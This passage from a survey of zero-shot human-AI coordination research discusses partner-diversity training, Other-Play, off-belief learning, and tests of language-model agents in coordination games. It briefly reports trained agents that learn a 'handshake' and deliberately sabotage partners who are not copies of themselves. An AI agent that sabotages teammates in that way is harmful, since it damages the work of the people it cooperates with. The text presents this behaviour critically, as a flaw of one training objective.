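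Random seeds produce variety by luck, so later methods reward partners for being different. Maximum entropy population-based training, or MEP, pays the pool a bonus when its members act differently in the same situation. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, write the quantity that the partners maximise as

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π̄(· | sₜ)) ) ],

where π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, α sets the size of the bonus, and H is entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If every partner in the corridor keeps left, H is 0. If half keep left and half keep right, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Partners that each choose a side by tossing a coin would earn the same bonus, and only the task reward counts against them.

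A measure that Zhang and colleagues used removes this ambiguity. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of a pool of N partners is

H(π̄) − (1/N) Σⱼ H(πⱼ),

averaged over situations. The second term subtracts each partner's own randomness, so a pool of coin-tossers scores zero. By this measure, MEP's pools were only slightly more varied than those of Fictitious Co-Play, at 0.336 against 0.309 across the five standard kitchens. In Forced Coordination, two of MEP's eight partners were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.005. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a pool trained with a term based on the same divergence, in which the partners also differ in skill.

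Partners can also differ in ways that don't matter to a teammate. Trajectory diversity rewards partners for producing different sequences of play, so a partner can be rewarded for taking a different route around a counter even if it does the same job. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, cite earlier work showing that such methods can yield minor variations of one policy.

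*PopGen* (2026) illustrates the problem with training partners that do not differ in the work they take on. In one test, the agent's partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. An agent trained with PopGen's pool put about five onions in the pots per game. A self-play agent put in none, and the agents from Fictitious Co-Play and MEP also kept to plating and did little when the partner had already taken that job. All the partners in this test were programs, so the result shows that the other pools lacked this kind of partner, but not how often people would play this way.

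### Partners that sabotage

A more aggressive approach is to train partners that cannot work with each other. A method called LIPO rewards each policy for scoring well with itself and badly with the rest of the pool:

J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − λ J(πᵢ, πⱼ), with λ > 0.

This works perfectly in the corridor. If the pool already has a policy that keeps left, a second policy that keeps left earns 1 − λ, while one that keeps right earns 1.

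In a longer task, a policy can satisfy the formula without being a useful practice partner. Chaudhary and colleagues describe how partners learn a "handshake", a signal by which a policy recognises its own copies. For example, a cook might step left and right at the start of a game and cooperate only if the other player does the same. Otherwise it sabotages the game, which lowers the cross-play score as the formula requires. Practice with such a partner is wasted because no cooperative person behaves like that.

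CoMeDi, a method from 2023, tries to prevent this with "mixed play". Some training games start from situations that arose between strangers, but the policy then continues with a copy of itself and must cooperate. A policy can no longer conclude from a failed handshake that its partner is a stranger, so sabotaging that partner may lower its own score. CoMeDi can also remove legitimate variety. Liang and colleagues tested it in the harder kitchen, where players can make onion or tomato soup, and none of the policies in its pool learned to use tomatoes. A partner making onion soup and one making tomato soup can permanently spoil a shared pot, and CoMeDi's training discourages pairs of policies that do this. As a result, the agent had never practised with a partner who wants to make tomato soup, even though that is a legitimate way to play.

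Kang and colleagues avoid rewarding failure at all. They pick a situation s̃ from earlier play and penalise a partner for coming close to it:

r̃ = r − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε),

where s′ is the situation the partner has just reached and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to complete the task, so it looks for another way. If the penalty falls on the left side of the corridor, the partner learns to keep right. Blocking something essential, such as the place where players pick up plates, would only produce an incompetent partner, so the method gradually stops choosing situations whose loss lowers the score a great deal. The agent itself never sees the penalties. It plays half its games with blocked partners and half with its own copies.

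The results with people are among the strongest of 2026. Forty participants each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven methods in five kitchens, without knowing which agent they were playing with. The agent trained with blocked partners had the highest average score in every kitchen, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and a generative method, and had the fewest collisions per soup delivered. Some of the margin may come from tuning, since Kang and colleagues chose the penalty size and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen, and their version of MEP had a pool of only four partners.

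### Generating new partners

A pool contains a fixed number of partners, while people vary continuously. The generative model that Liang and colleagues trained on human games can also learn from a pool, and they call the method GAMMA. They had the members of a pool play 100,000 games with each other and trained a variational autoencoder on the records. This is a pair of networks. The encoder q compresses the record τ of a game into a short list of numbers z, the hidden variable for style and skill. The decoder p predicts the player's next action aₜ from z and the game so far. Training maximises

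E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, τ₀…ₜ₋₁) ] − β D_KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution, so a designer can draw a new z at random and expect the decoder to behave like a plausible player, often one whose behavior falls between that of existing pool members.

The table gives the average scores of the nine agents that Liang and colleagues tested with people. The standard errors are 1 to 3 points.

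| Training partners | Uses human games | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that pool | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA model of that pool | No | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that pool | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human clone | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA model of human games | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
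| GAMMA model of the MEP pool, adjusted to human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

For every pool, the generative model had the higher average in both kitchens, although its advantage over MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = .64). The model could not produce behavior that was missing from its pool. CoMeDi's pool never used tomatoes, for example, and neither did the model trained on it. Liang and colleagues report a 60% advantage for their best agent in Counter Circuit. In the table, that figure matches the agent's advantage over CoMeDi, while its advantage over MEP was about 20%.

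Drawing z at random spends many games on partners the agent can already handle. Chaudhary and colleagues added an adversary, a second network that searches for values of z that give the agent trouble. They called the method GOAT. An adversary that simply tried to lower the score would choose hopeless partners, and in one of their tests it settled on partners such as one that stood still in a corner. GOAT's adversary instead maximises regret, the difference between what a partner σ achieves with its own copy and what it achieves with the agent:

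regret = J(σ, σ) − J(π, σ).

A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60. The partner that stands in the corner scores 0 with its copy, so its regret cannot be above zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The decoder stays frozen, so the adversary can choose among the players it generates but cannot train one to sabotage. As the agent learns to play with one kind of partner, the adversary switches to another.

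In games with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in the two-soup kitchen. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA or MEP. Chaudhary and colleagues think this is because all three were close to the best possible score. That explanation is somewhat doubtful, because in the table above, an agent that also used human games beat MEP by 15 points in the same kitchen.

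### Whether simulated partners cover what people do

Simulated partners that differ from one another may still all play differently from people. Liang and colleagues plotted encoded games on a map of playing styles and found that the simulated pools did not cover the full human range. In the two-soup kitchen, the clone-trained agent scored over 20 points more than each of the three pool-trained agents, which also suggests that the pools missed some of the ways people play.

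The ranking of Fictitious Co-Play and the clone in Counter Circuit is the reverse of Strouse and colleagues' overall result. Liang and colleagues built their pool from 8 self-play agents instead of 32, and their clone learned from more human games. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with the human proxy, a smaller pool lowered deliveries by only about 1.5 out of 10.6, so pool size probably does not explain the whole reversal. Which approach does better evidently depends on how much effort goes into each.

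The best reply to the objection comes from GOAT, which used no human data and still beat the clone-trained agent in both kitchens. The size of that effect is hard to judge from the paper's statistics. Each person played one game with each agent, yet one of the reported p-values is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, far smaller than 40 noisy scores could plausibly give. The analysis may have counted related observations as independent. Chaudhary and colleagues also left out the version of GAMMA that used human games, which was the best agent in the earlier study.

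Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that more varied training partners do not always produce a better agent. Their agent outscored five other methods when playing with people, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi. Yet its training partners came from only six self-play agents at three stages each, and by the Jensen–Shannon measure, their method's pools were the least varied of the four compared in both kitchens where people played. The agent had other advantages, since it trained across many kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next. Still, CoMeDi's pools were the most varied and did not produce the best partner for people.

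People may care about something other than the task reward, and this variety is hard to simulate because every partner in these pools learned by pursuing that reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward poorly matches how people approach a task, their method may produce poor partners, as would any method without human data.

### Cooperative incompatibility

An agent can also fail with a partner who was in its pool. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use the term cooperative incompatibility for an agent's inability to work with particular partners. In their example, a Fictitious Co-Play agent that makes only onion soup scores well with people who do the same but disrupts the plans of someone making tomato soup.

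Training for the highest average score makes an agent more likely to fail with uncommon partners. Suppose nine partners in a pool make onion soup and one makes tomato soup. An agent that scores 100 with the nine and 0 with the tenth averages 90. An agent that scores 85 with all ten has a lower average, so training selects the first agent, even though it cannot work with one partner in ten.

Li and colleagues detect the problem by asking which other policy each member of a growing pool scores highest with. If k of the n − 1 other members do best with policy i, its "preference centrality" is

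η(i) = 1 − k / (n − 1).

A value of 0 means that everyone does best with policy i, and 1 means that no one does. In a training run of MEP, the average reward kept rising, but after a while many policies scored higher with older members of the pool than with the newest ones.

Their remedy, COLE, gives each new policy more practice with the partners that are hardest to work with. The policy learns to maximise its average score with partners drawn from a pool, plus a weighted score with a copy of itself. COLE is more likely to draw partners that cooperate poorly with the rest of the pool. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred the COLE agent to the alternatives on several measures. The evidence that it scores higher comes from tests with other programs and a human proxy.

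### Larger tasks and larger teams

The number of possible conventions can grow much faster than the task. A task with ten independent choices, each with two equally good options, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible conventions. Strouse and colleagues found that 32 self-play partners were enough in their kitchen game, but warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool.

Kang and colleagues measured the effect in a task where four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. The goals can be assigned in 4! = 24 ways, or 40,320 with eight agents. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from other runs. With agents from other runs, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 236, GAMMA 146, and agents trained with blocked partners 957. An agent evidently does not need a stored partner for every possible assignment, provided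 its partners differ in ways that make it watch where the others are going.

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that varied partners alone are not enough in larger teams. Each extra person brings individual habits and creates new ways for the people to coordinate with each other. When a team is rewarded only after completing a long chain of steps, the simulated partners may never discover good teamwork, so the agent cannot learn it from them.

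They therefore give the simulated teams two bonuses, one for variety, as in MEP, and one for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up with a useful step, such as collecting an onion left on a counter. A separate network then learns to recognise which simulated team a stretch of play resembles, and the final agent earns extra reward when play becomes more like that of a high-scoring team.

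Sheng and Paleja tested the agent in two-player games with 10 people and in three-player games with 10 pairs of people. They compared it with MEP and GAMMA in three kitchens at both team sizes, and found significant gains in 4 of the 12 comparisons. With one person in a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, it scored 251, against 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. With two people in a three-player version of Forced Coordination, it scored 479, against 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA. But in the three-player version of the handover kitchen, teams of trained agents still scored below a simple strategy the researchers designed by hand.

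## The case for removing arbitrary conventions

Some researchers try to build agents that need no conventions, rather than preparing them for many. In the strongest form of this view, an agent should never rely on a choice its partner has no reason to share. If two options are interchangeable, a stranger has no reason to prefer either, so an agent that settles on one is guessing. It should look for an option that anyone who thought the task through would single out, even if the reward is slightly lower.

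An agent built this way doesn't need practice partners or recordings of people. It can cooperate with a stranger because both work out the same answer from the task.

### The lever game

The lever game illustrates the possible gain. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If all ten were worth 1 point, strangers could do no better than choose at random, and they would average 0.1. The lower value distinguishes the tenth lever from the rest, so both can choose it and always score 0.9.

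Suppose one player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability x and the other with probability y. They have no way to agree among the other nine, so their expected score is

J = 0.9xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)/9.

This is highest when x and y are both 1. The odd lever would remain the best choice at any reward above 1/9, the average reward from guessing among the other nine.

### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called Other-Play. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of renaming its states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. In a square room with the goal in the middle, swapping up and down is a symmetry if the robot's "up" and "down" moves are swapped too. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not.

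Formally, a symmetry φ maps states to states, actions to actions and observations to observations, one to one, so that

T(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = T(s, a, s′), R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a) and O(φ(o) | φ(a), φ(s′)) = O(o | a, s′).

A symmetry also turns a policy π into a renamed policy φ(π). If π pulls the third lever and φ exchanges the third and fifth, φ(π) pulls the fifth. Whereas self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), Other-Play maximises

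J_OP(π) = E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where every symmetry of the game is equally likely. The agent has to do well with a partner that follows the same policy under a random renaming.

The argument that independent designers can do no better has four steps:

1. The designers have agreed on a learning rule but not on names. If the rule can produce a policy, it is just as likely to produce any renamed version of it. Two designers therefore end up with φ₁(π₁) and φ₂(π₂), where chance picks φ₁ and φ₂ separately.
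2. Renaming the game in the same way for both players does not change their score. Undoing φ₁ for both turns J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) into J(π₁, φ₁⁻¹φ₂(π₂)).
3. Undoing one random symmetry and applying another amounts to applying a single random symmetry φ. The designers' expected score is therefore E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], which is J_OP.
4. A rule that maximises J_OP therefore gives them the highest expected score available. If one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot gain by using a different rule.

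The proof does not give the designers a way to choose among several different policies that tie for the highest J_OP. This gap led Treutlein and colleagues to the problem of tie-breaking.

The training program draws a random renaming for each agent separately at the start of each training game, so it does not need to compute the average over all symmetries. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 5! = 120 ways to rearrange the five colours as the symmetries. One agent may see the red cards as blue while its partner sees them as green. If an agent tries to use "red" to mean "play your newest card", its partner sees a different colour from game to game and cannot learn the code. The card numbers stay the same because players have to stack the cards in numerical order. This procedure works with any self-play algorithm, but the designer has to supply the symmetries.

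### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. Two of the methods included an auxiliary task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was safe to play, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
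| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents did badly with each other because they gave the same hints different meanings. In one case, an agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Other-Play removed codes of this kind while barely lowering the agents' scores with their own partners. But the auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did, and the best result came from using both. Hu and colleagues think the auxiliary task encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards.

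The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and with no information about either. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each bot, so neither bot got easier cards. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, with standard errors of about 1.2. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2 (p = .004).

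The difference is large for such a small test, but the self-play bot came from an earlier project, so the two bots may have differed in more than the renaming. The self-play bot's results are also a reason to be careful with cross-play scores, since it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, yet people still did badly with it.

### Conventions that Other-Play misses

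Other-Play cannot prevent a convention that treats all colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This code still works when the colours are renamed, but a stranger has no reason to interpret the hints that way.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, deal with such codes by controlling what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. A hint that a card is green conveys grounded information, since the card is green whatever the partner intended. The further inference that the card is safe to play depends on a convention. Off-belief learning starts from a simple policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and computes a new policy π₁:

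π₁(a | h) ∝ exp[Q(a | h) / c].

Here h is what the agent has seen and done, c is a small constant, and Q(a | h) is the reward the agent can expect from action a if π₀ chose all the past actions and π₁ will choose all the future ones. The agent can infer nothing about a random player's motives from its choice of hint, so it uses only the grounded information. It still expects sensible play from now on, so it has a reason to give useful hints.

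Hu and colleagues prove that for a given π₀ and c there is only one such π₁. The policy at the last move depends only on beliefs fixed by π₀, and the policy at each earlier move depends only on those beliefs and the policy at later moves. Independent training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy without anyone supplying the symmetries.

They illustrate the method with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can end the game for 1 point, pay 5 points to remove the wall, or signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off. Bob can then stop for 0.5 points or name the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and the pair ends with −5 + 10 = 5 points. If she signals and Bob reads the light as she intended with probability p, a guess is worth

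10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Signalling beats removing the wall only if p is above 0.75. For strangers p is ½, so the signal is worth nothing on average.

Self-play agents learned to use the light. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the wall instead and scored 5 with every partner.

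In Hanabi, off-belief learning without any conventions averaged 20.92 points when the agent played with copies of itself and 20.85 in cross-play. The agent knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it played. Researchers can then repeat the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀. A level 2 agent interprets hints as if they came from a level 1 agent, so it can infer that a partner who points out a card probably has a useful reason. By level 4, the cross-play score rose to 23.76.

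K-level reasoning, a model from behavioural game theory, is a simpler way to build up levels. A level 1 agent learns a best response to a random player, a level 2 agent learns a best response to level 1, and so on. It doesn't need a list of symmetries or, unlike off-belief learning, a simulator for replaying imagined situations. When Hu and colleagues tried it for the Other-Play paper, no level scored above 2.5 in cross-play.

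In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got k-level reasoning to work by training all the levels at once. Their own version of the usual procedure, which trains one level at a time, scored 17.17, and training the levels together raised this to 22.14. While a lower level is still changing, the level above cannot adapt to its exact habits and meets a wider range of situations. Adding a final agent that learned a best response to all the levels raised the score to 23.29.

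Both groups also paired their agents with a clone trained on human games. The table combines their results. The self-play agents had a different network design, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Method | Cross-play score | Score with human clone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
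| K-level, one level at a time | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels at once | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level with final best response | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Other-Play scored higher in cross-play than level 1 of off-belief learning but did much worse with the clone. Its agents had all learned to rely on number hints to show which card to play. Renaming did not prevent this because swapping numbers and colours is not a symmetry of Hanabi. The habit did not lower the agents' scores with each other, but with a bot that preferred colour hints, Other-Play averaged only 4.05.

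The table does not show whether k-level reasoning or off-belief learning works better with people. Cui and colleagues measured 16.00 for off-belief learning when paired with the clone, just below their best agent, while the original paper reports 16.76, just above it.

Cat and Dog shows a weakness of the k-level approach. A level 1 agent expects Bob to act at random, so it gains nothing by spending points to show him the animal and ends the game for 1 point instead. In Hu and colleagues' test, the higher levels then adopted arbitrary light signals and never learned the safe option of showing him the animal. Off-belief learning has a weakness when players act at the same time. In a one-step game like the corridor, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play and may settle on either side. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as moving first,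 but the resulting policy may depend on which player they choose.

### Building in symmetries or learning them

Other-Play encourages an agent to treat renamed situations alike, but does not guarantee that it will. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build the guarantee into the network. They run a network ψ on every renamed version x of its input, undo the renaming in each output, and average the results:

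S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ φ⁻¹(ψ(φ(x))), summed over all symmetries φ in a group G.

Renaming the colours changes the combined network's output in exactly the same way, so the network cannot favour one colour over another. The averaging also works on a trained agent. Using all 120 colour symmetries would be slow, so the researchers used groups of 5 and 10. Agents with the larger group averaged 16.08 in cross-play, against 15.32 for Other-Play. The standard errors were 0.42 and 0.65, so the gain could be due to chance. The share of games lost by running out of lives fell from 30.8% to 19.7%.

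Other-Play and these networks both need a designer who knows the task's symmetries, and in a large task nobody may know them all. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, let agents discover the symmetries and use a broader definition of them. An ordinary symmetry has to leave every rule of the game unchanged, whereas an expected-return symmetry only has to turn one of the best self-play policies into another that is equally good. Suppose two players can match on either of two buttons, and the buttons lead to the same total reward by different routes. Swapping the buttons changes the rules of the game, so Other-Play would not consider it. But the swap is an expected-return symmetry because it turns one convention into an equally good one, and strangers can fail to coordinate when they follow different conventions.

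Each agent first trains several self-play policies and freezes them. It then searches for renamings that keep these policies' scores high, and uses the best ones in place of the known symmetries in Other-Play. In Hanabi, agents with 11 learned symmetries averaged 21.64 in cross-play, agents given all 120 colour symmetries averaged 8.61, and plain self-play agents averaged 4.02. Hu and colleagues obtained 15.32, rather than 8.61, from Other-Play with a different learning algorithm, so the size of the advantage probably depends on the base method.

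The results were less encouraging in OvercookedV2, a version of the kitchen game with hidden information. Learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the agents' scores with their own partners fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the agents became much worse at the task.

The method also cannot resolve every tie. Muglich and colleagues describe a game in which two players choose levers twice, earn a point for each match, and see each other's first choice before making the second. With three levers, a good plan for strangers is to choose at random, then repeat the choice if they matched or both move to the lever neither has pulled if they did not. This earns 4/3 points on average. With two levers, a pair that matched the first time can either repeat the choice or both switch. These plans are equally good, but the players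 will not match if each follows a different one, and neither Other-Play nor the learned symmetries provides a way to choose between them.

### When every option looks the same

The corridor is another case where removing conventions is not enough. Exchanging left and right is a symmetry, and if the walkers choose only once, J_OP is ½ for every policy. Other-Play prevents the agent from assuming that its partner keeps left, but gives it no other basis for choosing a side.

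*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, published in October 2026, adds a signal that strangers can use during the task. The signal imitates how people follow each other's gaze. Each agent receives a map of where its partner's network was attending a moment earlier. During training, an extra loss term teaches the agent to attend to the objects its partner is about to attend to. The researchers combined this with Other-Play and called the method MATE.

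They tested it in a game where two players have to pick the same one of five cards. The players see the cards in different orders and colours, and they have seven steps to settle on a card before each makes a private choice. Other-Play stayed at chance, which is one match in five. High-entropy training, which gives agents an unusually large bonus for acting randomly, also stayed at chance, although according to the paper it has the best cross-play results in Hanabi. MATE agents matched in 87% of games with their own copies and 82% in cross-play.

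Part of this advantage comes from the extra information, since Other-Play agents could not see what their partners were attending to. However, agents that received the attention maps without the extra training term also stayed at chance. In OvercookedV2, where the agents often could not see the same area, MATE scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for high-entropy training. These differences are uncertain because the standard errors were 11 for Other-Play and 14 for high-entropy training.

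All the partners in these tests were AI agents, so the paper does not show whether the method would work with people. A robot would have to estimate a person's attention map from their eyes, head or movements, because a person does not transmit one.

### Focal points

People can often coordinate even when an abstract description of the task gives them no reason to choose one option over another. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend you had lost in New York City. The city has thousands of possible meeting places, and any of them would work if both friends went there. A famous landmark stands out because both friends know that it is famous. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

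Hu and colleagues acknowledge that focal points usually come from labels whose meaning both people share, and that their version of zero-shot coordination excludes such labels by definition. This is a serious drawback in an agent meant to work with people. If someone painted one of ten equal levers red, two people would probably both pull it. An Other-Play agent whose designer treated the levers as interchangeable would match its partner one time in ten. In the corridor, a robot that treats left and right as interchangeable can't make use of which side people usually take.

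The best argument for removing arbitrary conventions is that a convention helps only if both partners interpret it the same way. Where people keep left, a robot that has learned to keep right does worse than one with no preference. Evidence from Hanabi partly supports this argument. In Dizdarević and colleagues' tests with human proxies, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, beat an agent trained on a small set of human games but not one trained on the full set.

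### Language models as unfamiliar partners

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing, so they might know which labels people find natural. Agents trained only in a game cannot know this. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models coordinate with strangers in a set of small games. Some agents read a description of the game and chose each action during play, while others wrote a program in advance that covered both players' roles. The researchers told all the agents that the aim was to do well with independently developed partners.

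The agents often failed in Cat and Dog, where removing the wall guarantees 5 points. In one game between models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one signal and that removing the wall was very safe, but then decided that "light on" would usually mean cat. GPT-5.2 concluded that the natural meaning was dog, and did not consider stopping for half a point.

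Other models sent signals that conveyed nothing. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. When Grok 4.1 Fast played with a copy of itself, it averaged −0.75 points. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall when playing Alice, and usually stopped when playing Bob if they saw only a signal. This is the best policy with a stranger.

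The models also did not consistently treat the same signal as natural. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time in the standard game. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, although it could have earned 10 points with any consistent code.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all of which now have successors. The table shows how often each of these three models removed the wall when playing Alice, by how much reasoning the researchers allowed it to do first.

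| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped these models, especially Claude Opus 5, but it hurt GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that extra reasoning made the smaller models more likely to invent a convention and assume that their partner shared it. GPT-5.6 Sol also removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better partner.

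Labels did help in one game, which has two equally good signalling codes worth 10 points and a safe option worth 8. Methods that ignore labels choose the safe option. Programs written by different language models averaged 9.53 points with each other, because nearly all matched the cards to the actions in numerical and alphabetical order. In Cat and Dog, the same habit failed, and programs by different models averaged −0.51 points. Some programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a lit bulb meant dog.

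In a variant of the lever game, one lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow on it as a focal point. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the one with the higher reward. Either choice is reasonable, but partners who choose differently earn nothing.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short set of shared written principles. Under these principles, an agent should avoid any signal that it could replace with an equally good one, and any division of roles that the players could exchange. The test used Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. Without the principles, average scores in Cat and Dog ranged from −1 to 7 depending on the pairing. With them, all sixteen pairings scored exactly 5, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the models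 examples of good coordination from other games worked less well, and some pairings still averaged −1.

The principles also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, players have time to establish a code and then benefit from it. GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points with a copy of itself before it received the principles. Afterwards, it took the safe option in every round, so its average fell to 50. In the game where alphabetical order had worked well, the average score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10.

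In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for too long. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of games without the principles and 30% with them, as each player waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues point to a 2024 video of two driverless Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage as each tries to yield. Giving way is safe with a person who will go ahead, but two agents that always give way will block each other.

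The study paired AIs only with other AIs, so the results do not show how well people would understand these models. The closest comparison with people comes from a game in which one player shows a card as a clue to another card. Agents that chose their actions as they played scored about as well with each other as people had in earlier research, and gave similar clues. They did worse in a small version of Hanabi, where the written principles did not help. A common mistake there was for the agent receiving a hint to assume that its partner was following the "good touch principle", a convention under which players give hints only about cards that the team will eventually play.

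## The case for adapting to the partner during the task

A cook who circles the kitchen clockwise and one who circles it anticlockwise need opposite things from a partner, so no fixed route suits both. Even an agent without conventions of its own has to deal with those of its human partners. The case for adaptation is that the agent should work out which convention its partner follows and change its behavior to match.

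An agent can adapt to its partner without changing its policy, because a policy can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. An agent trained with many partners could in principle learn to recognise each kind. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that agents often don't learn this in training. Recognising partners takes memory and several distinct strategies, and a single compromise strategy that works tolerably with everyone is easier to learn.

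The paper illustrates the problem with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and either passes, for 0 points, or guesses the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. He then learns the true number. Alice chooses letters using a private code that gives each number its own letter. If all 4! = 24 such codes are equally likely and Bob learns nothing during the game, he expects ¼ − ¾ = −½ points per guess, so he should always pass. If he remembers which number each letter stood for, he can pass on the first three letters that are new to him and work out the fourth by elimination. He then knows the whole code and almost always finishes with 13 points.

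A single Bob trained with a small pool of Alices did about as well as a system that chose among specialist Bobs. With larger pools, the single Bob learned a compromise strategy and did worse than that system.

### Types and beliefs

The classical method of ad hoc teamwork starts with a library of partner types. A type is a complete guess about how a partner behaves, giving the probability of each action in each situation. As Mirsky and colleagues describe it, the agent starts with a probability for each type, often the same for all, and updates these with Bayes' rule as it watches its partner. If b(θ) is the current probability of type θ and the partner takes action a in situation s, the new probability is

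b′(θ) = b(θ) P(a | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) P(a | s, θ′), summed over all types θ′.

The agent then either plays the best response to the most probable type or chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all types, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the library for Coordination Ring has two types, clockwise and anticlockwise, and each starts at 0.5. A clockwise step has probability 0.9 under the first type and 0.2 under the second. After one such step, the probability of "clockwise" is

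0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

After a second clockwise step, the probability of "clockwise" is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04) ≈ 0.95. Each clockwise step multiplies the odds of "clockwise" by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each anticlockwise step divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the third step is anticlockwise, the probability falls to 0.72.

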